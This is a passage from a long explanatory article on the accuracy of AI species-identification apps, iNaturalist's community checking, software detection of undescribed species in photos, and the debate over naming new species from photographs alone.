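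The app still recognised the type of grassland in 80% of surveys, and in 98% the right type was among its top three. It works out the type from the known habitat preferences of the plants on the list. Many of the false records were foreign species with no preference on file, so they were left out of the calculation. A more detailed classification of plant communities, which needs a nearly complete list, was right in only 25% of surveys.

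A photo taken of something else usually shows an app even less of the plant. *Extracting secondary data from citizen science images reveals host flower preferences* (2024) used Pl@ntNet to name the plants in the public's photos of a Mexican wasp. The median confidence score for the top name was only 0.15. Species names matched the experts' 75% of the time at scores above 0.8, while genus and family names matched more than 90% of the time at scores of 0.5 and above. Tests that use only clear photos of plants would leave out most of these images.

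### Why a good score may not carry over

The weighted average accounts for changes in the mix of photos, but the accuracy for each kind of photo often changes too. Robillard and colleagues built a classifier to help non-specialists name Amazonian fish to genus, and reported 97.9% accuracy. When Campos, de Oliveira and de Oliveira Vieira (2024) tested it on a different set of fish pictures in *Well-intentioned initiatives hinder understanding biodiversity conservation*, it misidentified 82% of them and did no better than chance. They would limit it mainly to larger fish of commercial interest, or to cases where a wrong name has little effect on conservation decisions.

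O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026), in *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, argue that test scores normally fail to predict accuracy in use. A score is a good predictor only if the test photos vary in the same ways as the photos people will take, and no finite test set can do that for an open-ended task. A camera trap can catch an animal at any distance and angle, against any background, among any other species. Their main example is the network in *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms* (2020), which learned from over 3 million camera-trap images from 18 studies. It reached about 97% accuracy on images like those, but as little as 36% on other collections from the same region.

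Test scores may not rank models reliably. In a study of bird flocks, the models that did best on the standard measures of image analysis did not give the most accurate results when people checked them by hand.

Without any training on the site, BioCLIP 2 averaged 84% accuracy across the camera traps that Jeon and colleagues tested, though its worst result was 36%. Accuracy varied so much between traps that a project with one camera couldn't know in advance how well the model would do. Scores on database images can also understate accuracy in the field. Ridding and colleagues cite a 2021 test in which Flora Incognita named 79.6% of species correctly from database images and 85.3% in the field. The field score was presumably higher because a person standing in front of a plant can choose what to photograph.

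*Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop*, an October 2026 systematic review of camera-trap AI, treats how well classifiers work at new locations as an open question. Some studies report steep losses, while others report that classifiers trained on broad data from many sites transfer acceptably. Broad training data can't be enough on its own, because the network that fell to 36% had learned from 18 studies.

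O’Shea-Wheller and Murray want researchers to publish their test images and state the conditions under which a score should hold. They also recommend preview tools, which let people run a model on their own photos before they adopt it. This takes less work than it sounds. The margin of error for a measured accuracy p on n checked photos is roughly

±2√(p(1 − p) / n)

so 100 photos are enough to place an app that scores 80% somewhere between 72% and 88%. The photos have to be a random draw from those the project will really collect, though, and someone has to know the right names.

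### How iNaturalist's users check each other

On iNaturalist, the person who checks an identification is usually another volunteer. A record with the required data becomes research grade when it has at least two identifications and more than two thirds of them agree on a species. Two out of three is not enough, so a record with one wrong identification needs three correct ones, and a record with two wrong ones needs five.

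iNaturalist has tried for years to measure how often this produces the right name. In 2017 it asked experts to identify records without seeing the existing names. The experts agreed with the existing name for 88% of the first sample, and for 92% of a sample built from over 3,000 expert identifications, according to iNaturalist. Hiding the names stopped the experts from copying but also hid what the observer had meant to photograph. In one case an expert named a laurel sumac when the record was about the California brittlebush in the same picture. iNaturalist's *Identification Quality Experiment Update* (2017) describes another difficulty. If an expert stopped at the genus, the method counted the existing species name as too precise and therefore wrong, though the expert, working blind, might simply not have known that anyone could go further.

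The current series of experiments began in January 2024 and lets the checkers see the full record. iNaturalist draws a random sample of records and asks "validators" to identify them. People qualify as validators if they have been the first to give the same name to at least three records and the community later agreed. iNaturalist assumes the validators are right and compares their identifications with the name each record had when the sample was drawn.

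iNaturalist's *We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct!* describes the first round of checks, in which 887 validators reviewed 96% of 1,000 records, with about four people per record. Of the 534 research-grade records in the sample, 95% were correct, 3% uncertain and 2% incorrect. Among all records that were either research grade or still waiting for confirmation, 90% were correct.

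| Round | Records | Validators needed experience of the species | Research-grade records correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 1,000 | Anywhere | 95% |
| February 2024 | 1,000 | On the same continent | 97% |
| March–April 2024 | 10,000 | On the same continent | 95% |
| May 2024 | 10,000 | In the same country, where possible | 95% |

In the February round, only 79% of the records awaiting confirmation were correct, so a second opinion does seem to separate correct names from wrong ones, though it doesn't necessarily fix the wrong ones. Easy species reach research grade faster, which would make confirmed records more accurate even if checkers never changed a name.

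Thirteen of the research-grade records in the first round were wrong. Eight showed a different species from the one named, three had names that the validators thought were too precise for the evidence, and two had photos of several different organisms. iNaturalist estimated that around 350,000 records on the site had this last problem, and added a way for users to flag them.

These averages mostly describe well-known species. iNaturalist acknowledges that common, easy species such as mallards and monarch butterflies dominate its records. In the first round, a commenter noticed that nine of the 12 animal species in the African research-grade sample were almost impossible to confuse with anything else. By May 2024, four rounds had covered 12,464 research-grade records, but the samples of rare species were still too small for a confident estimate (iNaturalist, *Observation Accuracy Experiment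 v0.4 is Underway*, 2024). After two rounds, the estimate for rare African insects was based on five records and had a range of 15% to 95%. Among common species, the clearest case of low accuracy was European fungi, at 81% in the third round, with a range of 68% to 91% (iNaturalist, 2024).

iNaturalist ran another round in December 2025, and users have been picking over the results of round 0.6, from early 2026, in the forum thread *Accuracy Experiment*. Taxa with 100 or fewer records had the lowest accuracy and those with over 100,000 the highest. Newer records were more often wrong or uncertain than older ones. The person who started the thread suspects that iNaturalist now receives more difficult species from less well-studied regions. Another user offers a simpler explanation, that people have had longer to correct the old records. Comparing records of the same age from different years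 would settle it, but iNaturalist's charts don't do that.

### Checking by specialists

Western Australia has about 11,000 native plant species and no complete guide to them, so volunteers should find them hard to identify. In 2025 Mesaglio and colleagues published the results of an "identification blitz", in which 50 experts reviewed over 10,000 iNaturalist plant records from three national parks. About 7,000 of the records already had a species name, and 92% of those names were correct. According to Botany One's *The Wisdom of Green-Thumbed Crowds Brings Expertise to Western Australia*, the figure was 97% for research-grade records and 88% for those awaiting confirmation.

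The result supports iNaturalist's own estimate, and it comes from people whose expertise doesn't rest on how often they agree with other users. Accuracy varied a lot between groups, though. Names for sundews, which are popular and distinctive, were right 99% of the time, but 28.9% of names for *Geleznowia*, a genus of shrubs, were wrong. *Geleznowia* was easy to name until 2020 because biologists recognised only one species, but they now recognise seven.

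Most errors were close, with 83% in the right genus and 96% in the right family. The experts also gave species names to over 2,400 records that had been identified only to a broader group, and raised more than 5,000 records to research grade. In a few cases an expert used a photo to correct their own earlier identification of a pressed specimen, since pressing can destroy features that a field photo keeps. Specialists' reference labels also contain errors. In the 59 studies behind the expert standard that Wanigasinghe and colleagues used, experts misidentified 5% to 10% of plants.

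### What the validators could not judge

No number of validators can verify a feature that the photo doesn't show. Of the 14 uncertain research-grade records in iNaturalist's first round, seven had names that validators thought might be right, but they couldn't exclude alternatives. Validators disagreed on another four, and iNaturalist found no one able or willing to answer for the other three. iNaturalist doesn't count uncertain records as correct when it calculates accuracy. Counting them all as correct would raise the figure from 95% to 98%.

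Three of the four disagreements were about how much doubt to tolerate. iNaturalist suggests accepting a species name only if the chance of an alternative is below about 1%, and acknowledges that this is a matter of judgement. Two careful people can disagree about the same photo of a painted lady in California without either making a mistake, because a third similar species, the West Coast lady, also occurs there.

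Volunteer checkers can also struggle with records from outside the area they know. Someone who can identify a crab in eastern Australia, where it has two local look-alikes, may struggle to identify it in South-East Asia, where it has about six. Matching checkers to records by country helps less in a large country. In *Add geographical boundaries for accuracy experiments (Experiment 0.6)*, a Tasmanian who mostly identifies Tasmanian plants reports being asked about records from all over Australia. Some validators give only a genus for records from unfamiliar areas, which makes a correct species name look doubtful.

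A more serious problem is that iNaturalist picks validators by the name already on the record. For a grass spider labelled *Agelenopsis potteri*, it looks for people who have successfully named other spiders *Agelenopsis potteri*. People who think these spiders shouldn't be named to species from a photo may never qualify, because they always stop at the genus. A user raised this objection in response to the third round. Names that users give their own photos also count towards the three needed to qualify, and Loarie has conceded that someone could qualify by luck or by using the app's suggestions.

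Validators disagreed with each other on only 1.6% of records in the first round and 1.2% in the second, which iNaturalist took as a sign that their mistakes are rare. It also noted that these disagreement rates may be too low because validators could see one another's answers. Loarie argues that blind checking matters only for measuring the validators' skill, not the accuracy of the records. That is true if the names already on the records don't influence validators. A user who defends open checking points out that museum taxonomists read a specimen's old labels before writing a new one. But those taxonomists can also examine the specimen for a feature the last person missed, which a validator with one photo can't do.

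### Two people, one suggestion

Agreement between two people is good evidence when each has worked out the name alone. Take a photo that could show either of two look-alikes, and let p be the chance that one person names it correctly. A second person, just as skilled, copies the first name with probability c and otherwise judges independently. If the two names agree, the chance that they are right is

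p(c + (1 − c)p) / [p(c + (1 − c)p) + (1 − p)(c + (1 − c)(1 − p))]

| Chance that one person is right | Both agree, no copying | Both agree, copying half the time | Both agree, always copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.7% | 97% | 95% |
| 80% | 94% | 86% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 6% | 14% | 20% |

If the second person always copies the first, their agreement adds no evidence that the name is right. The same is true if both people pick the app's first suggestion without seeing each other's answers, because their shared answer is then only as likely to be right as the app's. This hardly matters for a bird as easy to identify as a mallard, but a photo of a grass spider may reach research grade on the app's suggestion alone.

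The bottom row shows that independent judgements aren't always enough. When most people share a false belief, such as that an S-shaped mark identifies queens of *Bombus cryptarum*, two separate judgements make the wrong name look more certain and do more harm than copying.

There is little good data on how often users accept an app's suggestion. In the e-Surveyor trial, 68% of volunteers typed in no species. Only a few changed a suggestion they thought was wrong, and they were not especially likely to be experienced. The app filled in the top name by default, however, so acceptance in this trial was probably close to the upper end of the range. On iNaturalist, an icon marks every identification that a user picked from the classifier's suggestions. iNaturalist's *How can I tell if someone selected a computer vision suggestion?* points out that the icon doesn't show whether the user trusted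 the suggestion or already knew the name and wanted to save typing. In comments on the accuracy experiments, several experienced identifiers say they pick names they already know to save typing, one of them because Latin names are a nuisance to type on a phone.

A commenter under the first round proposed an experiment to measure directly how much of the agreement on iNaturalist comes from copying. Two groups of identifiers would get the same records of difficult species, but only one group would see the earlier names and the app's suggestions. If that group agreed with the existing names much more often, the difference would show the effect of copying. The other group would still need the observer's notes, the place and the date to avoid repeating the problem with the laurel sumac.

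## Why a classifier does not recognise a species it was never taught

Two volunteers can agree on a wrong name for an organism because its species hasn't been named yet. Biologists have described about 2 million of an estimated 8.7 million species of animals, plants, fungi and other organisms with complex cells, according to *Harnessing artificial intelligence to fill global shortfalls in biodiversity knowledge* (Pollock, Kitzes and colleagues, 2025). iNaturalist's classifier has about 115,000 names, so it has no name for more than nine in ten of even the described species.

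Many of the species missing from a classifier's training set have names but few photos or none. *Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about 65% of the species in the Catalogue of Life, a global checklist, have any record in the Global Biodiversity Information Facility. *Improving Fungi Prototype Representations for Few-Shot Classification* (2025) reports that roughly 20% of confirmed fungi observations are of rare or poorly recorded species, which training sets often lack. Developers also leave out species on purpose when a classifier serves a single region. Researchers call any species outside the label set "unknown", whether or not it has a scientific name.

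### The nearest name wins

A softmax classifier divides a total score of one among the species it was trained on, so it always gives a photo of an unknown species a known name. If it was trained on only three butterfly species, the top one gets a score of at least a third, whatever the photo shows.

An unfamiliar butterfly can get a very high share for one known species instead of an even split. Suppose the Kraków app separated its two *Vanessa* species only by the width of the largest eyespot, about 2 mm in the painted lady and 4 mm in the American lady. Raw scores are weighted sums, so training could produce a rule in which the American lady's raw score gains 2 points on the painted lady's for every millimetre above 3 mm. A typical American lady, with 4 mm eyespots, then gets a share of 88%. An undescribed species with 6 mm eyespots gets 99.8%, although no American lady looks like that.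 Every training photo showed one of the known species, so nothing in training lowered the score of an eyespot for being too large.

A "none of these" label helps only if its training photos resemble the species that turn up later, and people cannot label photos of a species that no one has noticed.

### How software raises an alarm

The simplest novelty detector flags any photo whose top score is below a cut-off. To choose it, the developer runs the classifier on photos it did not train on, all of known species, and sets the cut-off so that, say, 5% of them fall below it.

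This method can flag a known species as unknown when it looks like another known species. The first Kraków photo, of a painted lady, had a top share of 57%, so a cut-off of 60% would flag it. Using the top raw score instead of the share avoids some of these errors. When a photo resembles none of the known species, all the raw scores can drop together, which leaves the shares unchanged but lowers the top raw score.

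Another method uses the list of numbers that the network produces for each photo before the last step. The software averages the lists of a species' training photos to get a centre for that species. For a new photo it computes

distance = the smallest of |h − m₁|, |h − m₂|, …, |h − mₙ|

where h is the new photo's list, m₁ to mₙ are the centres of the known species, and the bars mean the straight-line distance between two lists. If almost all painted lady photos lie within 8 units of their centre and a new photo lies 11 units from the nearest centre, the software flags it. Better versions also allow for the spread of the known photos, which may be wide in some directions and narrow in others.

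Both methods only report that something is unfamiliar. A more useful answer would be "an unknown species of this genus", and software can get there by modelling the genus as well as its species. Suppose a genus has two known species with average wing lengths of 10 mm and 14 mm, and a standard deviation of 0.5 mm within each. The species averages themselves vary around 12 mm with a standard deviation of 2 mm. A specimen from an unseen species of the genus could then have almost any length between 8 and 16 mm. The software compares how well each explanation fits a length x, using the height of the bell curve:

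fit = exp(−(x − m)² / 2v) / √(2πv)

Suppose a classifier knows two species, which average 10 mm and 14 mm, each with a variance of 0.5² = 0.25. For an unseen species, it uses an average of 12 mm and a variance of 2² + 0.5² = 4.25. A 12 mm specimen fits "unseen species" about 700 times better than either known species, so the classifier names only the genus. But a 10.5 mm specimen fits the 10 mm species about three times better than it fits "unseen species". If an undescribed species averages 10.5 mm, the classifier will give most of its specimens the name of the 10 mm species.

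### What DNA added in an insect test

*Classifying the unknown* (Badirli, Picard and colleagues, 2023) applied the genus idea to insects. Its model uses a photo and a DNA barcode of each specimen, and groups species around their genus in a statistical hierarchy. The collection in the 2021 preprint had 32,848 specimens from 1,040 described species. The researchers withheld 243 species from training to stand in for undescribed ones.

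| Information used | Known species named correctly | Withheld species placed in the right genus |
|---|---|---|
| Photo and DNA | 96.66% | 81.39% |
| DNA only | Not given in the summary | 73.39% |
| Photo only | 39.11% | 35.88% |

Adding DNA barcodes to the photos raised genus accuracy for the withheld species by about 45 percentage points, while adding photos to the barcodes raised it by 8. A barcode doesn't depend on the angle, the light or a missing leg, and species of one genus usually have more similar barcodes than species of different genera. The photos still removed about 30% of the errors that remained with DNA alone, so they held some information that the barcodes lacked.

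The photo-only figures are a poor guide to how well AI can identify species from photos today. In Live Science's *AI is rapidly identifying new species. Can we trust the results?*, Picard said that some of the pictures, which came from a public database, "were actually quite bad". *Advancing Taxonomy with Machine Learning* (Nanni, De Gobbi and colleagues, 2025), which rebuilt the test, reports that the original researchers also used a ready-made image network without training it further on their insect photos. By comparison, Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on photos of 2,497 North American moths, and it named about 90% of test photos correctly.

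The test was easy in one respect. In the rebuilt version, which follows the original procedure, the withheld species came only from genera with at least three species, and about 70% of each genus stayed in training, so every withheld insect had close relatives that the model had trained on. The model couldn't have correctly placed an undescribed species from a genus with no training photos.

Nanni and colleagues also assembled a more realistic test set of 40,050 specimens that have a genus but no species name in the barcode database. They treat these as undescribed species. Some probably are, but a specimen can also lack a species name because no specialist has looked at it.

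### Unknown moths that resemble known ones

Chen and colleagues ran a much larger test of novelty detection from photos alone. They trained classifiers on the moths of three regions and compared 38 detection methods. In place of undescribed species, they used described moths recorded in or just outside each region that the classifiers had not trained on. They also tested the methods on moths from Australia, and on insects and arachnids that aren't moths.

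The results are AUROC scores. An AUROC score is the percent chance that a random photo of an unknown species gets a higher alarm score than a random photo of a known one. As in the bird test, a score of 50 is no better than guessing. The table shows the best score any method reached.

| Region and number of known species | Unknown moths from the same area | Unknown moths found in Australia | Not moths |
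|---|---|---|---|
| North-eastern North America, 2,497 | 87.4 | 95.1 | 95.9 |
| Western Europe, 2,603 | 86.0 | 94.8 | 96.5 |
| Central America, 636 | 90.0 | 94.0 | 92.5 |

In all three regions, the local unknown moths were the hardest to detect and the most similar to the known ones. In North America, 75% of the local unknown species shared a genus with a known species, compared with 12% of the Australian ones. An undescribed species will usually turn up among its relatives, so the first column matters most for discovery. Its results are slightly better than a real project could expect, because the best method varied from cell to cell and a project has to choose one in advance.

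Flagging photos with a low top share, the simplest method, did about as well as any, scoring between 86.0 and 86.7 on local moths. Using the top raw score, which should be better, scored only 73.8 in North America and 70.7 in Europe. A standard distance method scored about 94 on non-moths in both regions but under 74 on local moths. Another, which measures the distance to the nearest training photos, scored about 77 in two of three North American training runs and 39 in the other, which is worse than guessing. A project can't tell which kind of run it has without testing on unknown species.

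Chen and colleagues also checked that the detectors were responding to the moths and not the background. The AUROC of the low-top-share method fell from 80 to 47 when they masked the moth in each photo, but only to 76 when they masked the background.

Training on extra species helps in places where the label set is small. The extra species don't get names that the classifier can give. Their photos only teach the network what a moth outside the label set can look like. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUBE*, refine this by giving each known species its own "resembles this one but isn't" output. If z is the raw score for a species and e is the raw score for its "isn't" output, the chance of an unknown look-alike is

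exp(e) / (exp(z) + exp(e))

With z = 3, the result is 12% when e = 1 and 73% when e = 4. Training raises e when the photo shows one of the extra species that most resemble the known one. The method also stores an average list of numbers for each extra species and flags a new photo that lies closer to one of these averages than to the species it would otherwise name.

On local Central American moths, CUBE reached 95.8, far above the 90.0 in the table. Most of that gain came from the setup Tan and colleagues used, which had a newer type of network and images 224 pixels wide, compared with 126 in the earlier test. With the same setup, a method that had scored 86.9 for Chen and colleagues scored 95.0, and a plain classifier trained without extra species scored 92.9. For a project with limited time, using larger images is probably a better first step than a more sophisticated method of detecting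 unknown species.

General-purpose models can reply in words that they cannot identify a species. *TerraIncognita* (Chiranjeevi, Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of these models on insect photos, with instructions to answer "Unknown" at any taxonomic level where they were unsure. One set had 200 photos of 100 well-documented species from iNaturalist. The other had 237 photos from Central and South America, mostly of insects that an expert could identify only to order or family. The researchers call these insects "novel", meaning that few or no labelled photos of them exist, not that the species are new to science.

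| Model | Known insects given a species name | Novel insects handled correctly, mostly by answering "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 61% | 55% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47% | 68% |
| o3 | 32% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 78% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 88% |

A model that ignored the photos and randomly declined to name species would get two figures adding up to about 100%. The best total is GPT-4.1's 116%, so none of these models separated known from novel insects well. Claude 3 Opus has the top novelty score, 87.76%, and never gave a species name to a known insect. Two other models have the same score and named almost no known insects, so 87.76% is probably the score for always answering "Unknown".

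The first column counts any species name, right or wrong. Declining was often sensible on both sets, because no model scored above 3 out of 100 for getting the species right. Current models are several versions newer and presumably name more of the known species. Chiranjeevi and colleagues see such models as a way to sort photos for experts, not to replace the experts.

### Blurred photos and silent look-alikes

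A detector measures how unfamiliar a photo is, and a blurred photo of a common moth is unfamiliar too. Blur removes the wing pattern that would have given the right name a high score, so the shares are spread more evenly across the names and the top one falls. Blur also moves the photo's list of numbers away from the species' centre. A sharp photo of an undescribed moth produces the same two signals.

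The moth benchmark doesn't show how often this happens. Chen and colleagues took known and unknown species from the same kind of source, so that the photos would differ only in the species. They also left out the lower-quality images from insect cameras, because too few have labels. In the field, poor photos will probably add false alarms that the benchmark scores don't include.

An undescribed look-alike causes the opposite problem. Suppose the alarm scores of known and unknown species follow bell curves with the same spread, and the averages are d standard deviations apart. If the developer sets the cut-off so that 1% of known photos trigger a false alarm, the share of unknown photos that the detector catches is

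Φ(d − 2.33)

where Φ is the bell-curve function from the bumblebee calculations.

| Distance d | AUROC | Unknown photos caught, 1% false alarms | Unknown photos caught, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1% | 5% |
| 1 | 76 | 9% | 26% |
| 2 | 92 | 37% | 64% |
| 3 | 98 | 75% | 91% |
| 4 | 99.8 | 95% | 99% |

If the new species looks exactly like a known one (d = 0), the detector flags it no more often than it flags the known one. The three bumblebee species grouped under the name *Bombus lucorum* are close to this case. A novelty detector trained on photos of all three under that name would have treated each of them as familiar.

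On the same assumptions, a detector that scores 86 to 90 on local moths catches roughly 20% to 30% of photos of unknown species at a 1% false alarm rate. At CUBE's score of 95.8, it catches a little over half. These are averages, and the detector mainly misses the species closest to a known one.

### Ninety real finds among ten thousand alarms

Even a good detector mostly raises false alarms when undescribed species are rare. Suppose 100 of a million photos show undescribed species, and a detector catches 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags 90 of those 100 photos and 9,999 of the other 999,900, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged photos shows an undescribed species.

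The share of alarms that are real is

rt / (rt + (1 − r)f)

where r is the share of photos that show undescribed species, t is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the false-alarm rate. For the same detector, it depends heavily on r:

| Photos of undescribed species | Photos flagged, out of a million | Share of flagged photos that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,089 | 0.9% |
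| 1 in 1,000 | 10,890 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 18,900 | 48% |
| 1 in 10 | 99,000 | 91% |

A detector's alarms are more often right when more of the photos show unknown species, so using it on a little-studied group in a tropical forest can do more good than improving it. This also makes some published results look better than they are. In the first version of *Open-Set Recognition of Novel Species in Biodiversity Monitoring* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested detectors on moths from Barro Colorado Island in Panama. The detectors caught 90% to 97% of the photos of unknown species, and 83% to 88% of their alarms were right. But 133 of the 160 species (83%) were unknown. If each species had about the same number of photos, a program that flagged every photo would have been right about 83% of the time.

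Tan and colleagues ran a harder test with photos from the same island, apparently mixing the unknown moths into the benchmark's 18,163 photos of known species. CUBE's AUROC was 96.1, but its average precision, roughly the share of flagged photos that really show unknown species across all cut-offs, was only 38.8%. With the cut-off set to catch 95% of the unknown moths, it also flagged 16.1% of the known ones. With 197 unknown photos, that means about 187 correct flags and 2,900 false ones, so about 6% of the flagged photos showed an unknown species.

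The detector in the million-photo example is better than any of these. It catches 90% of photos of untaught species with 1% false alarms, which requires an AUROC of about 99.5 if the scores follow bell curves. At CUBE's setting for the Panama moths, the million photos would produce about 161,000 alarms for 95 real finds.

An expert can remove most of the false alarms, but checking 10,089 photos at 30 seconds each takes 84 hours. If the expert recognises 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real finds, about 86 real finds and 100 false alarms remain, so nearly half of the remaining photos are worth following up. The expert never sees the ten photos that the detector missed.

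Repeated sightings can remove many false alarms without an expert. Suppose the camera takes a second photo of every animal and the software flags only animals that trigger the alarm both times. If the two alarms are independent, false alarms fall from 9,999 to about 100 and real ones from 90 to 81, so about 45% of the remaining alarms are real.

Errors in two photos of the same animal are unlikely to be fully independent, though, because a moth with worn wings or a rare colour form looks odd in every photo. If just 0.2% of the known animals are like that and trigger the alarm every time, they add about 2,000 false alarms, and the share of alarms that are real drops to about 4%. A second photo is therefore better evidence if it shows another individual on another night.

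Grouping the flagged photos by similarity takes advantage of that. Thirty photos of one undescribed moth should produce similar lists of numbers and form a cluster, while blurred photos of many species should scatter. The expert can then look at one or two photos per cluster. Look-alikes remain a problem because they can share a cluster, as the wolves and jackals did.

A tight cluster of moths unfamiliar to the classifier may still belong to a species that biologists named long ago. On Barro Colorado Island, 74 of the 133 species that the classifier had not been trained on already had names. The other 59 are probably undescribed, because their DNA barcodes differ by more than 1.5% from the closest match in the reference database. Even a perfect detector of species outside the training set would therefore have flagged more described species than undescribed ones. Telling the two apart requires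 a specialist, the scientific literature and, for many insects, DNA.

### Moth stations

Moths suit automatic monitoring because they come to ultraviolet light and people can identify many of them by sight. The UK Centre for Ecology and Hydrology helps run a network of stations known as AMI, for automated monitoring of insects. Each has a light and a whiteboard that attract moths, and a motion-activated camera that photographs them. The stations run on solar power and also record animal calls and bat ultrasound. Jenna Lawson, a biodiversity scientist at the centre, told Live Science that 32 stations were in use and produced far more data than people could go through.

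Katriona Goldmann of the Alan Turing Institute in London is using supercomputers to train the models that sort the moth pictures, then shrinking them to fit on small computers at the stations. The models should name the familiar moths and flag the rest as species that were probably not in their training data.

The stations remove some causes of false alarms because the background is always the same board, the moths are always about the same distance away, and the camera can record a species many times over a season. However, *Insect Identification in the Wild* (2024), which introduces the moth collection that Chen and colleagues built on, lists very similar species, uneven numbers of photos and differences between training photos and field images as the main difficulties.

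The label sets are also least complete where moths are most diverse. The Central American classifier covered 636 species, while Chen and colleagues found photos of another 1,724 described species recorded in or near the region. Most alarms at a station there would come from moths like these, and adding them to the training set would prevent many of the alarms. *BugNet* (Grele and Richards, 2026) presents a system for insect cameras that uses the hierarchy of groups above species and is intended for places where most species are unknown to science. There, a correct family or genus for every moth may be more useful than a few species names.

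A station also can't supply DNA, which helped most in the study by Badirli and colleagues, because it photographs a moth and lets it fly away. This leaves biologists without a specimen on which to base a formal description. When the software flags the same unfamiliar moth several nights in a row, someone has to catch one.

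## How a new species first noticed in a photo is confirmed

A new moth species has no scientific name until a biologist publishes one. The biologist has to explain how the moth differs from its closest relatives and, in nearly every case, place a specimen in a collection. A photo can prompt this work, and a few biologists have argued that it can sometimes replace the specimen.

### The rules for naming a species

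One set of rules covers animal names, and another covers plants, algae and fungi. The International Commission on Zoological Nomenclature (ICZN) maintains the animal rules, known as the Code. The Code's *Article 13. Names published after 1930* requires authors to state in words the features they believe set the new species apart. The ICZN recommends summing these up in a diagnosis, which compares the species with its relatives. *Article 16. Names published after 1999* also requires authors to declare that the name is new and choose a name-bearing type. This is usually a single specimen, the holotype, and if it still exists, the authors must name the collection that will keep it.

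A DNA sequence can serve as the description of a new species if the paper prints the sequence itself. Saying only that a gene differs by 3.57% from a relative's doesn't count, because that doesn't identify a feature. The ICZN added both examples to the Code through *Declaration 47*, which took effect in 2025 as a temporary measure until the next edition.

The type specimen determines which species a name refers to. When biologists split one species into several, the old name stays with the species that the type specimen belongs to.

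Botanists also need a description or diagnosis and a type, but the details differ. Until the end of 2011, the description had to be in Latin. The International Association for Plant Taxonomy's *Chapter V. Valid publication of names* lists two names for groups of rock cress that are invalid because their author described the groups in German in 1936. Since 2007, the type of a new plant species has had to be a real specimen, except for microscopic algae and fungi that are hard to preserve.

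Both codes also contain recommendations, which authors can ignore without losing the name. According to the botanical code, names that go against its recommendations "are not examples to be followed" (quoted in slides from ECPGR, 2019, a European programme for plant genetic resources).

Neither code requires anyone to test whether the species is real. The diagnosis of a new animal species only has to list features that supposedly separate it from others, and the zoological Code doesn't require peer review. Other taxonomists judge later whether the species is real, and they need something to examine.

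### A fly named from photographs

In late 2014 Stephen Marshall, a Canadian entomologist, photographed two large black and yellow flies in the Ndumo reserve in South Africa. A fly caught there escaped before anyone could preserve it. In *New species without dead bodies*, Marshall and Evenhuis (2015) named the species *Marleyimyia xylocopae* from the photos alone. They believed no one had done this for an insect before.

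The photos showed enough to diagnose the fly as a new species. Biologists had only three other specimens of the genus, from two described species, both with clear wings. The new fly's wings are dark nearly all over, and the hair on its back is black in front and yellow behind. Field photos can also record colours, soft parts, posture and behaviour that a dried insect loses.

Marshall and Evenhuis had to estimate the fly's length, 18 to 20 mm, from the width of a blade of grass in the picture. The photos didn't show the underside of the abdomen, part of the hind legs or the small balancing organs behind the wings. Nobody could take DNA or dissect the genitalia, which help tell many similar flies apart. *A commentary on the practice of using the so-called typeless species* concludes that a photo can't support a description when the species differ in their internal structures.

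Marshall and Evenhuis called specimens the gold standard and saw little risk that taking a few insects would harm a population. Their argument for naming species from photos applied when no specimen was available, because the insect had escaped or the law forbade collecting or export. They expected such cases to multiply as restrictions grew and more naturalists took photos instead of collecting insects. If good photos make a species easy to recognise, they argued, it should have a proper name rather than a number in a list of undescribed species.

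Marshall and Evenhuis relied on a clause in ICZN's *Article 73. Name-bearing types fixed in the original publication*. Under this clause, an author who chooses an illustration as the holotype has legally chosen the specimen it shows, even if that specimen no longer exists. The type of *M. xylocopae* is therefore the fly in the photo, not the photo. Marshall and Evenhuis also read the rule about naming a collection as applying only to specimens that someone still has.

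### The case against photo types

Amorim, Santos and colleagues (2016), in *Timeless standards for species delimitation*, objected mainly that nobody can go back to a photo to check a feature it didn't capture. Suppose biologists later find that two species of fly match the Ndumo photos and differ only in their genitalia. Nobody could tell which one Marshall had photographed, and therefore which should keep the name.

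In a paper that named a second fly species from two photos, Marshall and a colleague had already written that biologists could choose a replacement type specimen if the description turned out to fit several species. Amorim and colleagues reply that this assumes someone will find another specimen and leaves the burden to others.

Hidden species are common enough to be a practical concern. Biologists once treated the *Bemisia* whiteflies, an important group of crop pests, as one species and later as two, but they now recognise at least 24 that look the same.

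Amorim and colleagues also point to an owl that ornithologists named *Strix omanensis* in 2013 from photos and sound recordings made in Oman. The only similar owl known in the region was *Strix butleri*. Two years later, other researchers were able to examine the 19th-century type specimen of *S. butleri* because it had been preserved, and they found that it probably belonged to the same species as the Omani bird. The Omani owl therefore already had a name, *S. butleri*, and the more widespread owl that people had been calling *butleri* needed a new one.

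The two sides also disagreed about fakes. Marshall and Evenhuis accepted that people can fake photos but noted that they can tamper with specimens too. Amorim and colleagues replied that scientists exposed the famous forgeries by re-examining the specimens, including a modern latrine fly set in ancient amber that had fooled a leading entomologist. The worry about faked photos was easier to dismiss in 2015 than it is now, after an AI tool turned an oriole in a photo into a blackbird without its user intending any deception. Marshall and Evenhuis did at least archive their photos publicly so that others could check them.

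Opponents argued that biologists could simply publish the photos and call the animal "*Marleyimyia* sp." until someone catches one. This documents the find without formally naming the species, although informal labels are harder to search for and two teams may use different ones for the same species.

In September 2016 *Nature* published a letter with 35 signatories, *Species can be named from photos* (Pape, Allison and colleagues, 2016). Within weeks, 493 taxonomists and other researchers who work with collections signed a rebuttal, which *Nature* declined to publish. It appeared elsewhere as *Photography-based taxonomy is inadequate, unnecessary, and potentially harmful for biological sciences* (Ceríaco, Gutiérrez and Dubois, 2016). Its signatories argue that the clause on illustrations exists to protect names published in the early days of taxonomy, and that the ICZN should stop authors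 using it for new names.

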